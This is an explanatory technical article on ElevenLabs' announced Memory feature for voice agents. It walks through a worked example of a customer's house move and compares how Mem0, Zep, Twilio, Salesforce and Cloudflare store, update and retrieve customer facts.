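# Memory and Routines for ElevenLabs voice agents

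## What ElevenLabs announced and how its voice agents work

On 11 November 2026, at a summit in New York, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced two features for ElevenAgents, its platform for building, running and monitoring voice and chat agents. Mati Staniszewski, the chief executive and co-founder, presented them. Memory would let an agent recall what a returning customer told it in earlier conversations. Routines would automate multi-step work before, during and after a conversation, such as calling back a mortgage applicant.

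A voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation and can take actions through other systems, such as looking up an order or booking an appointment. ElevenLabs sells its voice agent platform to companies, which use it to talk to their own customers. Here, "business" means the company that deploys an agent, and "customer" means the person who talks to it.

Besides Memory and Routines, ElevenLabs announced Interaction Engine, a system that manages the timing of a conversation and picks a language model for each part of it. It also announced an app called ElevenAI for meeting notes and dictation, help for businesses that want to fine-tune AI models on their own data, a Partner Program, and a Marketplace.

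### What had been released by early December 2026

In *Building the interaction layer for AI*, the company's own account of the day, Murphy (2026) presents both features as future products. He writes that Memory "will let" an agent build up a record of a customer and that Routines "will allow" users to automate the work around a call, and he lists both among several updates "coming to ElevenAgents". He switches to the present tense when he describes what an agent with Memory does, so a quick reader could easily think the feature is finished. He dates the fine-tuning roughly, to the coming months, but gives no date for Memory.

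Two weeks later, neither feature appeared in the public documentation. ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents*, its overview page, listed about thirty capabilities on 25 November, from phone connections to A/B tests, but not Memory or Routines. It did list "workflows", which are a tool for designing the course of a conversation and are separate from Routines.

The changelog is better evidence because it is so detailed. The entries ElevenLabs published between the summit and 2 December include single bug fixes, such as one for agents that read internal reference codes aloud. They also cover products that most businesses cannot use yet: a beta tool that checks audio for a watermark, and a telephone integration in limited availability that ElevenLabs switches on for one workspace at a time. If Memory or Routines had gone into open beta, an entry would very probably have appeared, but the changelog has no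 entry for a release, a beta or a price. ElevenLabs could still be running a private trial with a few businesses, which it would have no reason to list in a public changelog.

ElevenAI came out sooner, as an experimental preview available by 13 November, according to TecStudio's *ElevenLabs lança ElevenAI para notas de reunião e ditado em equipes* (2026), so not everything presented at the summit was still only planned. The most recent company news is from 3 December, when *AI agent orchestration gets a voice with IBM and ElevenLabs* (Anthony, 2026) covered the partnership between the two companies and mentioned reports that ElevenLabs was seeking funding at a valuation of $33 billion. On the public evidence, Memory and Routines had been announced, but businesses could not yet buy them.

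### The company and its scale

ElevenLabs raised its first funding in 2022, alongside a text-to-speech model. Agents came later and are now its fastest-growing product. In a post of 2 September 2026 introducing its new chief revenue officer, ElevenLabs (2026) reported over 15 million conversations a week, or about 25 new conversations every second. It named Meta, Stripe, Klarna, Hasbro and Deutsche Telekom among its customers. On 30 September, in a post about an employee share sale that valued the company at $22 billion, ElevenLabs (2026) gave the same weekly figure and said it had tripled since February. The jobs it listed were refunds and exchanges, insurance renewals, phone plan upgrades, medical appointments and access to public services.

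These counts come from the company itself. When it announced its new chief financial officer on 8 September, ElevenLabs (2026) said it had launched 10 million agents. At 15 million conversations a week, that averages 1.5 weekly conversations per agent. Presumably, most of the agents are abandoned experiments and a much smaller number of large deployments handle most of the conversations. In the same post, ElevenLabs reported that large organizations supply 55% of its revenue, up from 40% a year earlier, which is consistent with that interpretation.

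The total number of those conversations doesn't show how many come from repeat callers, which is the more relevant figure for Memory. The listed jobs suggest that the share is not small, since people renew insurance every year and tend to stay with a phone company for a while.

### One turn of a conversation

Suppose a customer calls an online shop because the hiking boots she ordered are too small, and the shop's voice agent replies. According to ElevenLabs' documentation, four components work together to produce that reply: a speech recognition model, a language model, a speech synthesis model and a turn-taking model.

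Speech recognition comes first, turning her voice into text. In this design the later steps work from that text, so a mishearing affects them too. Murphy's example is confusing cycloserine, which treats tuberculosis, with cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system. ElevenLabs built a separate medical recognition model partly to distinguish such words, and since the summit it has opened the live version of that model to every ElevenAgents workspace.

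Meanwhile, the system has to work out whether she has finished speaking, which is hard because people pause mid-sentence. If she says "the order number is" and goes quiet while she looks for the email, an agent that answers at the first silence will talk over her. An agent that always waits three seconds will seem slow, or the customer may think the line has dropped. The turn-taking model handles this timing. ElevenLabs has also been working on the problem in speech recognition. Its Scribe v3 Live recognition model, which was in the company's changelog by 16 November, can hold back a stretch of text until the speaker's turn is over, whereas a simpler method would close it at the first pause.

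Then the language model, an AI model that takes in text and produces more text, writes the reply. Its input includes the business's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the conversation so far and a description of the tools the agent may use. The model can request a tool before it replies. For the boots, it would probably request the tool that looks up orders in the shop's database. The software runs the lookup and adds the result to the input, and the model then uses it to write a reply, perhaps that a larger size is in stock and can go out tomorrow.

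The business chooses which language model does this. By 2 December the choice included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, among the strongest models available. ElevenAgents runs both at low reasoning effort unless the business changes the setting, so the model uses less computation before it answers. ElevenLabs does not give a reason in the changelog, but an obvious one is that more reasoning would leave the caller waiting longer in silence. If a reply still takes too long, the agent can speak short filler phrases. In the same changelog, ElevenLabs raised the limit on additional fillers a business can set from 7 to 30.

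The last step is speech synthesis, which turns the written reply into a voice. ElevenLabs' current models for this are Eleven v4 and a faster variant, v4 Turbo. On 28 September, *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) presented v4 Turbo as the version for uses where delay matters. If the customer interrupts while the agent is speaking, the software drops the rest of the audio and the cycle starts again with what she has just said.

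ElevenLabs also offers speech-to-speech models, called Realtime, which let a business pick one model for the voice conversation instead of assembling the chain itself. The two versions, Eleven Realtime v1 Mini and v1 Max, began rolling out gradually on 19 October and were available to every workspace by mid-November. A business that wants to choose its own recognition, language and synthesis models still needs the chain. Murphy describes Memory as a feature for ElevenAgents agents in general, so it is unclear whether Memory will work the same way with both designs.

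### Why a new call starts empty

During the call about the boots, the agent seems to remember what the customer says. If she mentions early on that she needs the boots for a trip on the 20th, the agent can take that into account ten minutes later, because the software gives the language model the conversation again at every turn. The model itself doesn't learn from the call, since its parameters were set during training and don't change when people talk to it.

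The software doesn't use that input again after she hangs up. Suppose she calls again a week later and the new boots still have not arrived. The software assembles a new input with the same instructions and tools, but without the earlier conversation. The agent can still look up her order, but it has no record that she is going away on the 20th, which is why she is calling and why the delay is serious.

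The agent in the first call did have working memory, which Fini's *AI agent memory*, a glossary by a company that sells support agents, describes as a buffer holding the recent turns of the current session. Working memory is the easiest kind to build. For the other kinds, somebody has to decide what to keep after the session ends and where to store it.

ElevenAgents already keeps a history of conversations that the business's staff can search by keyword or by meaning. It can also group them by end user, so an employee can see everything one customer has said. The first call about the boots may well be stored there as a transcript, but it affects what the agent says in the second call only if something copies the relevant part into the language model's input.

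Some developers already give their voice agents information from outside the current call. ElevenAgents lets a business fill in variables for each conversation, so an agent can start a call with the customer's name or account type. Outside suppliers go further. Zep's *ElevenLabs Agents*, a guide from a memory software company, shows how to insert stored context through a relay between the platform and the language model. SurrealDB's *ElevenLabs*, from a database company, describes a lookup during the call and a webhook after it. The webhook is an automatic web request that one system sends to another when the conversation ends and the transcript is ready to store.

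The communications company Twilio, which sells its own memory product, illustrates the difference with a travel booking. An agent without memory has to ask which flight and hotel the customer wants, while an agent with memory opens by confirming a 10 a.m. departure, an aisle seat and a hotel room with a firm mattress. This is advertising, and the example is a favorable one because the customer's tastes have not changed since last time. But it describes the mechanism correctly. The second agent need not be cleverer than the first, because it performs better by reading information about the customer before it speaks.

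Loading every old transcript at the start of each call might work for a customer who has called twice. For one with years of calls, the input would be long, which costs more to process and can slow the reply. ElevenLabs already tries to avoid much smaller inefficiencies. In its changelog, it warns businesses against putting the current time into an agent's instructions, because text that keeps changing interferes with prompt caching, which saves money and time by reusing the work a model has already done on an unchanged stretch of input. Old transcripts also contain a lot of outdated information. For example, the 20th no longer matters once the customer has come back from her trip. A useful memory therefore has to be selective, and somebody has to decide what goes into it.

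### The CRM and what it leaves out

Most businesses already keep a selective record of their customers in a customer relationship management system, or CRM, the main database of who their customers are and what they have bought. A human clerk usually has the CRM open during a call, and a voice agent can look things up in it through a tool.

A CRM stores much of its data in predefined fields. For the shop, these might be name, email address, delivery address and past orders. The data is easy to search and trust because a delivery address is always in the same place and anyone can see whether it is filled in. But a fact without a field has no obvious place to go. The shop's designers may have created a field for shoe size, but probably not for the date by which a customer must have her boots.

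ElevenLabs wants Memory to fill this gap. Murphy says the CRM remains the primary customer record, while Memory holds details from conversation that "never had a field", such as preferences, constraints and upcoming occasions. His example is a customer who prefers Spanish and can only talk after 5 p.m.

The preference for Spanish is the weaker part of that example. Fini's glossary lists language and communication preferences among the typical customer facts that a support system copies from the CRM, so many businesses evidently have a field for it. The trip on the 20th is a better case, and so is the 5 p.m. rule in many companies. A clerk could still record these in the free-text notes that CRMs commonly include, but the clerk has to think of it, usually with the next caller waiting, and whoever takes the following call has to read the note.

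## Memory: a phone customer who moves house

Murphy explains Memory with the example of a planned house move, which a CRM rarely has a field for. A phone subscriber mentions that he is moving in March. When he calls again in April, the agent asks, without being reminded, whether he would like to transfer his service to the new address, and it "retires the old one". The service is presumably a fixed line or home internet, since mobile service isn't tied to a home address.

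Murphy's description of Memory is about 200 words long and, as of early December, was still the only one ElevenLabs had published. It lists four steps. The agent recognizes a returning customer whose identity the business has verified, and recalls what he said before. After each conversation it distills what he said into a structured record, which it updates when he returns.

### What ElevenAgents can already do

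The existing list of customers and their conversations uses an ID that the business supplies when a conversation starts to identify each customer, according to ElevenLabs' *Users*. The list contains no facts drawn from those conversations. Matching an ID is also weaker than authenticating the customer. ElevenLabs warns in its changelog that the customer email its Salesforce integration passes to an agent "is not a verified identity".

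The agent can recall details about a customer if the business already has them and makes them available. According to ElevenLabs' *Personalization*, a webhook can fetch this data from the business's own server at the start of a conversation.

The existing feature closest to the distilling step is data collection. A business defines an item it wants from each call, such as the reason for calling, and a language model fills it in afterwards. The business can restrict the answers to a list, and according to ElevenLabs, the software has discarded answers outside that list since November. This keeps the data tidy, but somebody has to think of each item first, as with the CRM. Memory would need to pick out facts that nobody listed in advance and merge what a customer says in different calls. The changelog lists no existing feature that merges information across calls.

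### Spanish, and only after 5 p.m.

In Murphy's other example, the customer speaks Spanish, and the agent "remembers and acts on it". The agent has to read the record surprisingly early to act on either his language or his hours.

To greet the customer in Spanish, the agent needs his preference before it speaks. On an ordinary phone call, authentication usually comes after the greeting, so either the software chooses the language from weaker evidence, such as the caller's number, or the call opens in the wrong one. To follow the 5 p.m. rule, the software that places the business's outbound calls has to check the customer's record before dialing and know his time zone. Murphy doesn't say how the Spanish greeting or the 5 p.m. rule would work.

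### An illustrative memory record

ElevenLabs has not shown what a memory record looks like, so the one below is invented. It attributes all the details from Murphy's two examples to one man.

Before his first call the record is empty. On 12 February 2027 he calls about a bill. He confirms that he lives at 14 Oak Street, asks to continue in Spanish, and says that he can only talk after 5 p.m. and is moving to 8 Mill Lane next month. After the call, the record might look like this:

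| Fact | Source call | Date stated | Applies from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives at 14 Oak Street | Call 1 | 12 February | Not stated | Current |
| Prefers Spanish | Call 1 | 12 February | 12 February | Current |
| Can only talk after 5 p.m. | Call 1 | 12 February | 12 February | Current |
| Moving to 8 Mill Lane | Call 1 | 12 February | March 2027, day unknown | Planned |

He said "next month", but the record has "March 2027". The software has to convert the date when it writes the record, because an agent that read "next month" in April would take it to mean May.

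He doesn't call again until 9 April, so the second call starts with the same four rows. This time he has a question about a charge, and he calls at 10:40 in the morning. The agent asks whether he has moved and wants to transfer his service. He says that he moved on 27 March and that he does. Afterwards:

| Fact | Source call | Date stated | Applies from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives at 14 Oak Street | Call 1 | 12 February | Not stated | Ended 27 March |
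| Prefers Spanish | Call 1 | 12 February | 12 February | Current |
| Can only talk after 5 p.m. | Call 1 | 12 February | 12 February | To confirm |
| Moving to 8 Mill Lane | Call 1 | 12 February | March 2027, day unknown | Completed |
| Lives at 8 Mill Lane | Call 2 | 9 April | 27 March | Current |

### A plan is not yet a fact

A poorly designed extraction step could have recorded the February remark as "lives at 8 Mill Lane". That record would have been wrong for the next 43 days, or permanently if the sale had fallen through. Mail the company sent him in that time could have gone to someone else's house.

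Even Murphy's own sentence is hard to turn into a row. His subscriber "mentioned he was moving in March", which could mean that he is moving in March or that he mentioned it in March. The first reading is more natural, but if the second is right, the date of the move is unknown, and an agent that assumed in April that he had already moved might be wrong. Customers often talk like this, so the language model that distills their calls will have to leave some dates blank, as it should have done here with the day of the move.

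Once March is over, it is safer for the software to ask the customer whether he has moved than to change "planned" to "current" automatically, because the date shows only that he meant to have moved by then. Murphy's agent does ask, but Murphy doesn't mention the customer's reply before saying that the agent retires the old address. This is probably just shorthand, but the reply matters. The builders may be late, so that he is now moving in June, or he may have moved out while his partner has stayed at Oak Street and wants to keep the line. In the second case, his home address has changed but the service shouldn't move.

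### Replacing the old address without erasing it

The simplest way to update a record is to overwrite it. That works well enough for the next call, since the agent only needs the customer's current address.

He may later dispute his bill. He paid for 13 days of service, between 27 March and 9 April, at a house he had already left, and he may feel that the company should have acted on what he told it in February. The second table shows a clerk when he moved, when he confirmed the move and when he first mentioned it. If the software had overwritten the address and kept only the date of the call, he would seem to have moved on 9 April.

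The word "retires" suggests that ElevenLabs intends to mark old facts and keep them, but Murphy doesn't explain this. Other developers treat replacement as a separate part of the design. *Agent memory on Elasticsearch* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a memory system built on a search engine that includes supersession, in which a newer fact replaces an older one.

Keeping the old address creates a smaller risk. If the software gives the language model both addresses without marking which is current, the agent may offer to send an engineer to Oak Street. To prevent this, the software can keep the history in storage and give the model only the current rows.

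A correction also needs to be handled differently from a change. Suppose he says in April that the house is number 18, and that the agent must have misheard him. Unlike Oak Street, which was his address until he moved, 8 Mill Lane was never correct. The record should mark the 8 Mill Lane row as an error, so that staff know to look for anything the company did because of it.

### Details that expire

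The customer said in February that he could only talk after 5 p.m., but in April he called at 10:40 a.m. He may have changed jobs, or he may have had a day off. He hasn't withdrawn the rule, so deleting it would be rash, but it may no longer apply, in which case the agent would be putting off calls until the evening needlessly. The second table lists the rule as "to confirm". Customers rarely report such changes themselves, so the agent would have to ask.

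One option is a time limit. *Add memory*, by another voice-AI company, Speechify, describes a setting for the number of days after which a voice agent stops retrieving a fact. The phone customer's two calls are 56 days apart, so with a 30-day limit the agent would have forgotten the move by the second call and could not ask about it. With a 90-day limit it could ask, but the preference for Spanish would lapse on 13 May unless a later call renewed it.

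*The Art of Knowing* (QCon AI, 2026), an abstract by an engineer at the sales-software company Clay for a talk scheduled for 15 December, says that what a product knows about a customer "goes stale fast". That is true of the house move but probably not of the customer's language. Schwartz's system also includes decay, which generally means giving a fact less weight as it ages. If decay depended only on age, it would weaken both facts at the same rate. A better design would set the expiry by the kind of fact, or give a row its own end date when the customer mentions one. Murphy writes only that the agent "holds on to details that matter later", and doesn't explain how it would recognize them or when it would discard them.

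### When Memory and the CRM disagree

Murphy's house-move example doesn't fit well with his rule that the CRM stays primary. The CRM probably had no field for the plan to move, but it certainly has one for the address, so it's unclear which system the agent changes when it "retires the old one". If the agent changes only the memory record, it will talk about Mill Lane while the bills still go to Oak Street. If it changes the CRM, it is editing the company's main database on the basis of one sentence in a phone call, and many businesses would want a check on that.

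Decagon, which sells customer service agents, promotes its *user memory* as a complement to a business's existing systems that avoids a duplicate layer of data. Duplication is hard to avoid with an address, because once a customer mentions it in conversation, there can be two copies, which can later differ.

Suppose the subscriber changes his address on the company's website on 30 March. The CRM is now correct but the memory record is out of date, so in April the agent asks him about something he has already dealt with. Giving the CRM priority fixes this. But if he tells the agent instead and the update never reaches the CRM, the same rule makes the next agent read out Oak Street, and he has to explain the move again, which Memory was supposed to prevent. If the newest statement always takes priority, a misheard house number can replace an address the company had verified.

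Under a cautious rule, the agent would use the CRM for any fact that has a field there, and ask the customer when Memory holds a newer, conflicting statement. "Primary" might mean something like this, but Murphy doesn't give a rule for conflicts.

The two systems can hold different addresses and both be correct. If the engineer can't come until 16 April, the customer lives at Mill Lane for almost three weeks while his line is still at Oak Street. Software that compared two fields called "address" would report an error. Twilio displays customer traits and memories separately, so it is at least easier to tell what kind of information an agent is using.

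### What ElevenLabs has not said

ElevenLabs has not disclosed the storage format. "Structured record" could mean fixed fields or a list of dated sentences. Speechify's *Memory* takes the second approach, storing up to five short facts from each call, each with a confidence score. Sentences can hold anything a customer brings up, but fixed fields would make it easier for the phone company to find every customer who is moving in March.

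ElevenLabs also hasn't explained how the software will choose facts for a call. With five rows it can use all of them, but after ten years of calls it probably can't. *Memory* from Synthflow, another voice agent platform, adds a summary of past interactions to every new conversation, while Speechify picks out the most relevant facts. But in Murphy's example, the man called in April about a charge, and a search for facts related to charges could easily miss his move. To raise the move unprompted, the software also has to look for plans whose dates have passed.

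It is unclear whether anyone will be able to view and correct a record. If a clerk could see the row for 8 Mill Lane next to the call it came from, the clerk could replay the call and fix the number. Without such a view, the customer may have to notice the mistake himself and tell the agent.

Murphy also leaves open whether a business's agents will share records. The customer might discuss his bill with a support agent in February and reach a sales agent in April. In Salesforce's *Agentic Memory*, what one agent learns is available to the next agent the customer talks to. ElevenLabs' list of users already covers every agent in a workspace, so sharing looks feasible, but a business might not want its sales agent to use everything a customer told support.

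ElevenLabs has not said whether Memory will be on by default. Speechify has businesses switch memory on for each agent, and Decagon advertises opt-in storage. According to ElevenLabs' changelog, call queueing is on by default for new agents and detection of noisy surroundings is off. Neither feature builds up a record of a person over several years, so these defaults are a poor guide to what the company will do with Memory.

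## Customer memory built by developers, Twilio and Salesforce

A phone company that wants its ElevenLabs agent to remember a subscriber's house move can build that ability without waiting for Memory. ElevenAgents can already contact the company's own server at the start of a call and again after it, and a developer can use those two connections to build a memory system. Other companies sell such systems ready-made, and their documentation covers how to store, replace and find a fact in much more detail than Murphy's announcement does.

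### Before the agent speaks

Take the subscriber's second call, on 9 April, and suppose the phone company receives its calls through Twilio. While he hears the line ringing, ElevenAgents sends a web request to the company's server, as ElevenLabs' *Twilio personalization* describes. In this example the field names are real and the values invented:

```json
{
  "caller_id": "+12025550147",
  "called_number": "+12025550100",
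  "agent_id": "agent_support",
  "call_sid": "CA_example",
  "conversation_id": "conv_0409"
}
```

The only thing in the request that identifies the subscriber is his phone number. The server looks it up in the company's database, finds him, and replies:

```json
{
  "type": "conversation_initiation_client_data",
  "user_id": "subscriber_20418",
  "conversation_config_override": {
    "agent": {
      "language": "es",
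      "first_message": "Hola, ¿en qué puedo ayudarle?"
    }
  },
  "dynamic_variables": {
    "address": "14 Oak Street",
    "plans": "Said on 12 February he would move to 8 Mill Lane in March",
    "contact_hours": "After 5 p.m."
  }
}
```

The user ID identifies the customer to ElevenAgents. The entries at the bottom are dynamic variables, values that the software inserts into the agent's instructions for one conversation. The company writes the instructions once, using variable names in double curly braces as placeholders. If one line reads "Plans the customer has mentioned" and ends in a placeholder, the February remark appears there before the language model writes its first reply. These lines differ for every caller, so they are best placed near the end of the instructions, where prompt caching still works for the text before them.

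Some values, such as a token that lets a tool open the subscriber's bill, should never reach the model. According to ElevenLabs' *Dynamic variables*, a developer can mark a variable as secret so that the software uses it only in the headers of web requests.

The response also lets the agent greet him in Spanish, because the language setting arrives before the agent speaks. The company has to permit such overrides in the agent's security settings. The greeting still depends only on the phone number, so if his daughter calls from the same phone, the agent will speak Spanish to her too.

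ElevenLabs limits the server's response to 256 KB, or roughly 40,000 words of English. A ten-minute call at 150 words a minute comes to 1,500 words, so the server could send more than 25 complete transcripts. Inputs would become too slow and expensive well before they reached the size limit.

A more serious restriction is that a failed or late response can prevent the conversation from starting, so the company's phone line depends on its customer database. ElevenLabs asks for a response within a reasonable time but doesn't say how many seconds that is. A careful developer would set a short deadline and have the server return empty values when the database is slow, so that the caller still reaches an agent. The response has to include every variable the company has defined for the agent, even for a first-time caller, with entries such as "none known".

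The lookup runs for new inbound phone calls and for some new text conversations, including those on WhatsApp. It doesn't run when someone uses a widget on the company's website or an app built with ElevenLabs' development kit, so the page or app has to supply the variables itself. If the subscriber has logged in, the login identifies him more reliably than a phone number would. But if a developer builds the memory only for phone calls, the same agent won't remember anyone on the website.

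On outbound calls, the `caller_id` field holds the company's number and `called_number` holds the customer's, so a server that always searches by `caller_id` would look up the company's number instead of the customer's.

### After the customer hangs up

After ElevenLabs' software analyzes the finished call, a second webhook delivers the results. According to ElevenLabs' *Post-call webhooks*, they include the transcript, a short summary, the user ID and the variables from the start of the call. The company's server then has to identify what is new. One way is to give a language model the transcript and the existing record and ask for a list of changes.

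ElevenLabs leaves that step to the business. It publishes a recipe for what it calls "stateful conversations", but the recipe is much simpler than the feature Murphy describes. The sample code saves the transcript, reduces the summary to a list of topics and passes the list to the next call. For the subscriber, the list might be "billing, moving house", without the month or the address. The developer even has to write the function that picks out the topics.

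The sample also appears to contain a mistake. It reads the user ID from the call's metadata, but in ElevenLabs' example of the data, the ID is one level higher. A developer who copied the code unchanged would probably not save the facts under the right customer, so the next lookup would find nothing.

A failure in this webhook is less obvious than one in the lookup, because the call has already gone well. ElevenLabs can resend the transcript if the business has turned on retries, but it switches the webhook off after ten or more failures in a row with no successful delivery in the past seven days. The agent keeps taking calls, so the company may not notice until customers complain that they have to repeat themselves. The server should also check the cryptographic signature on each delivery. Otherwise, someone who found its address could send a fake transcript and write false facts into a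 customer's record.

ElevenLabs' Users page shows when each customer last made contact, with which agent, and how many conversations they have had. Clicking a row opens that customer's conversations in chronological order, but there is no summary, so a clerk who wants to know when the subscriber is moving has to open the February call and look. To search for the subscriber, the clerk must enter his complete ID, subscriber_20418. If the company uses a subscriber number as the ID on the phone and an email address on the website, the page will presumably list him as two people.

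### What Mem0 and Zep add

Mem0 and Zep are memory services that a developer can connect to an ElevenLabs agent, so the business doesn't have to write its own extraction and search. They connect at different points and receive very different amounts of the conversation.

Mem0's *ElevenLabs*, an integration guide, gives the agent two tools, one for adding memories and one for retrieving them. During the February call, the language model would have to identify the move as worth saving and use the first tool to save a sentence such as "Customer is moving to 8 Mill Lane in March". Mem0 would receive that sentence and a user ID, but not the rest of the call. In April the model would use the second tool to send a search query, and Mem0 would return the matching memories.

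This keeps most of the conversation away from an outside company. But the model has to decide what to remember while it is also dealing with a bill, and if it doesn't call the tool, Mem0 stores nothing. Retrieval can fail in a similar way. For agents that retrieve memories and then ignore them, Mem0's troubleshooting advice recommends writing more explicit instructions.

Zep recommends against tools for this purpose, because the model may skip a search it needs and each request adds a delay that customers notice. Its relay instead runs on every turn. It sends the customer's latest words to Zep, gets relevant context back in the same exchange, adds it to the model's input and later saves the model's reply to Zep. Zep therefore receives the whole conversation, including anything private the customer mentions. The business also has to run the relay, and if it goes down, the agent has no language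 model to write its replies.

The two services also treat an old address differently. Mem0 used to update and delete memories, but now it only adds them, according to Mem0's *Platform*, a guide to its new algorithm. When someone moves from New York to San Francisco, Mem0 keeps both cities, with information about time, and relies on search to rank the current one higher. The subscriber's record would likewise contain both Oak Street and Mill Lane, and the agent would get the current address only if search ranked it correctly. Developers can set an expiration date for facts that are true only for a limited time. After that date, searches leave the memory out by default, but it stays in storage, according to Mem0's *Add Memories*.

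The new algorithm also stores what the agent says. This matters if, for example, the agent promises to transfer the line on 16 April, because the subscriber will expect the company to do so. In the ElevenLabs integration, however, Mem0 receives the promise only if the model includes it in the text it passes to the tool.

Zep marks an outdated fact as no longer valid and keeps it. As Zep's *Facts* describes, each fact can have four dates, which separate what happened in the world from what happened in the database. For the subscriber's old address they would be:

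| Zep's field | Meaning | Value for "Lives at 14 Oak Street" |
|---|---|---|
| `valid_at` | When the fact became true | 12 February |
| `invalid_at` | When it stopped being true | 27 March |
| `created_at` | When Zep recorded it | 12 February |
| `expired_at` | When Zep marked it as ended | 9 April |

These dates would help in the billing dispute, but the first one is wrong. The subscriber had probably lived at Oak Street for years, and 12 February is only the day he mentioned it. When a statement contains no start date, Zep uses the date of the conversation. Zep cautions that the dates don't prove that a fact is true.

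### Twilio: extraction, reconciliation and recall

Twilio (2026) announced on 6 May that its Conversation Memory was generally available. Twilio's *Conversation Memory key terms* defines three kinds of information that the product keeps about a customer. Traits are stable attributes in named fields, such as a plan or a language, and a business can import them from its existing systems. Observations are short free-form phrases drawn from conversations, and summaries recap a whole conversation. The subscriber's address would be a trait, and his intention to move would be an observation. The division between traits and observations is close to the one Murphy describes between the CRM and Memory.

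Twilio's software extracts observations when a conversation closes or becomes inactive. It then compares each new observation with those already in the profile. According to Twilio's *Conversation Memory concepts*, there are three possible results:

- If the observation doesn't match or conflict with anything, the software adds it.
- If it contradicts an existing observation or adds detail, the software updates the existing one. A customer whose favorite dish was sushi and is now pizza ends up with only pizza in that observation, and "vegetarian" can become "vegetarian (since 2020)".
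- If it contradicts an existing observation but lacks concrete detail or evidence, the software discards it.

The discard rule keeps careless remarks out of a profile, but it could also keep out important ones. Suppose the subscriber calls in late February and says that the move might be off. The remark conflicts with the plan in his profile and gives no new date or address, so Twilio's software might discard it, though a person taking notes would write it down. If it did, the agent would ask him in April about transferring his service to a house he never bought.

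Overwriting also makes the bill harder to sort out. Twilio says every change can be traced to its source conversation, so a clerk may still be able to reconstruct the history from the calls. But the observation itself doesn't have Zep's separate dates for when a fact stopped being true and when the software recorded the change.

To find observations for a new call, Twilio combines a search for matching words with semantic search, which finds text by its meaning. A model converts each stored sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The model's developers train it so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The search converts the query in the same way and returns the sentences whose lists are closest to it. A common measure of closeness between two lists *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

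cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. A search for "Relocate my broadband" can therefore find "Moving to 8 Mill Lane in March", although they share no words. Word matching is better for street names and order numbers, which need an exact match.

Either method could still miss the house move when he asks about a charge. The risk depends partly on how many results the business requests. According to Twilio's *Using Conversation Memory APIs*, a recall request returns up to 20 observations and 5 summaries by default. For billing, Twilio estimates about ten observations per conversation. At that rate, the subscriber would have about ten after one call, and a default request would return all of them, including the move, unless the business had set a minimum relevance score. After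 three calls he could have more than 20, and the agent would get only the 20 ranked highest.

A developer can get around this at the start of a call by leaving both the query and the conversation ID out of the request. Twilio then returns the most recent observations and summaries, whatever their subject. These would include the move if the caller last called in February, but might not if he had called five times since.

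An ElevenLabs agent could use Twilio's memory too. During the lookup, the phone company's server would request the subscriber's observations and put them into a dynamic variable. After the call, it would write new observations to his profile. Twilio's automatic extraction covers conversations that run through its Conversation Orchestrator product, so the phone company might have to extract observations itself from calls handled by ElevenAgents. Twilio charges for each successful search, including searches that find nothing.

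Twilio's *Conversation Memory overview* rules out using the product for workflows subject to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or PCI, the security standard for payment cards. It also says the product isn't meant for sensitive information about individuals. Customers may still share such information, for example by mentioning a hospital stay to explain a late payment. Twilio describes its screening for such details as minimal and tells businesses to review the profiles. A business can rewrite individual observations through Twilio's API.

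### Salesforce: summaries, facts and preferences

Salesforce says its Agentic Memory extracts information during the conversation, with its customer data platform, Data 360, processing the accumulated messages at intervals and making the results available within seconds. If a customer hangs up by accident and calls straight back, the agent may already have a record of the first call, whereas Twilio's software would not create one until the first conversation closed or went inactive.

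Salesforce keeps a summary of each session's topics, decisions and outcomes. It also builds up profile facts and preferences for each customer. Profile facts, such as a name, an employer or an important date, persist indefinitely. Preferences include communication style and scheduling habits. Each preference has a confidence score between 0 and 1, capped at 0.75 if the software inferred the preference and the customer never stated it. Preferences fade by default unless later conversations reinforce them.

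Salesforce varies the lifetime by the kind of information, but only the subscriber's 5 p.m. rule falls in the right category. "Moving in March" is a key date, so it would probably be a profile fact and persist indefinitely, while "Prefers Spanish" would probably be a preference and fade.

Salesforce has other ways to retire the memory of the planned move. It stores each memory as a database record. Salesforce's *Ai Participant Insight DMO* lists the record's fields, which include a source reference, an optional end date and a status. When a user updates a record or the software merges several, the old records become inactive, and searches can filter them out. If the extraction step gave the planned move an end date in April, the record would expire on time.

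Bhonsle, Abraham and Govindarajan describe the engineering behind the product in *How Agentic Memory Enables Durable, Reliable AI Agents*. For each possible memory, the software decides whether to add it, update an existing one, delete one or do nothing. Smaller, cheaper models handle much of this work. One approach they consider promising is to give trusted company records priority over casual remarks in conversation. Like any rule that favors the CRM, this would keep Oak Street as the address until somebody corrected it in the CRM.

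The same engineers write that retrieval uses similarity search and returns only a small, relevant part of what Salesforce has stored. Salesforce also offers a simpler method. Its *Fast Mode* describes a direct lookup by person and conversation, without semantic search or a language model to rank the results. This is arguably better for the April call, because no ranking step can leave out a house move as irrelevant to a bill. But the input could become long after years of calls. Salesforce's *Agentic Context* describes assembling this material on every turn, which would make a long record even more expensive.

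Salesforce's agents may share less of what they learn than its product description suggests. Salesforce says that each agent reads only its own data, and Fast Mode leaves out memories that other agents extracted. A phone company that wants its sales agent to know about a move that a customer mentioned to its support agent should test whether this works before relying on it.

### The designs side by side

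Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells a memory service that writes an answer for the agent, while the other services return stored facts or summaries for the agent's model to read. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes how a model reads the best matches and writes the answer in ordinary language. This shortens the agent's input, but it adds a model call that could get an address wrong. Cloudflare also keeps the original messages and searches them alongside the extracted memories. If the extraction step had missed the subscriber's move in February, a search could still find the message that mentioned it.

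The table compares these designs with what Murphy has said about Memory.

| System | What it stores | Who extracts it | How the agent gets it | Who can edit it | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by the business on ElevenLabs' webhooks | Whatever the business chooses | The business's server | Dynamic variables at the start of the call | The business | The business's own database |
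| Mem0 | Facts, including outdated ones | The agent picks the text and Mem0 extracts facts from it | A tool request during the call | The business can add and delete memories | Mem0's platform |
| Zep | Facts with start and end dates | Zep, from every message | A relay adds context on each turn | The business can delete facts | Zep's service |
| Twilio | Observations, summaries and traits | Twilio, after the conversation; the business can import traits | Semantic search and word matching | The business, through an API | A memory store at Twilio |
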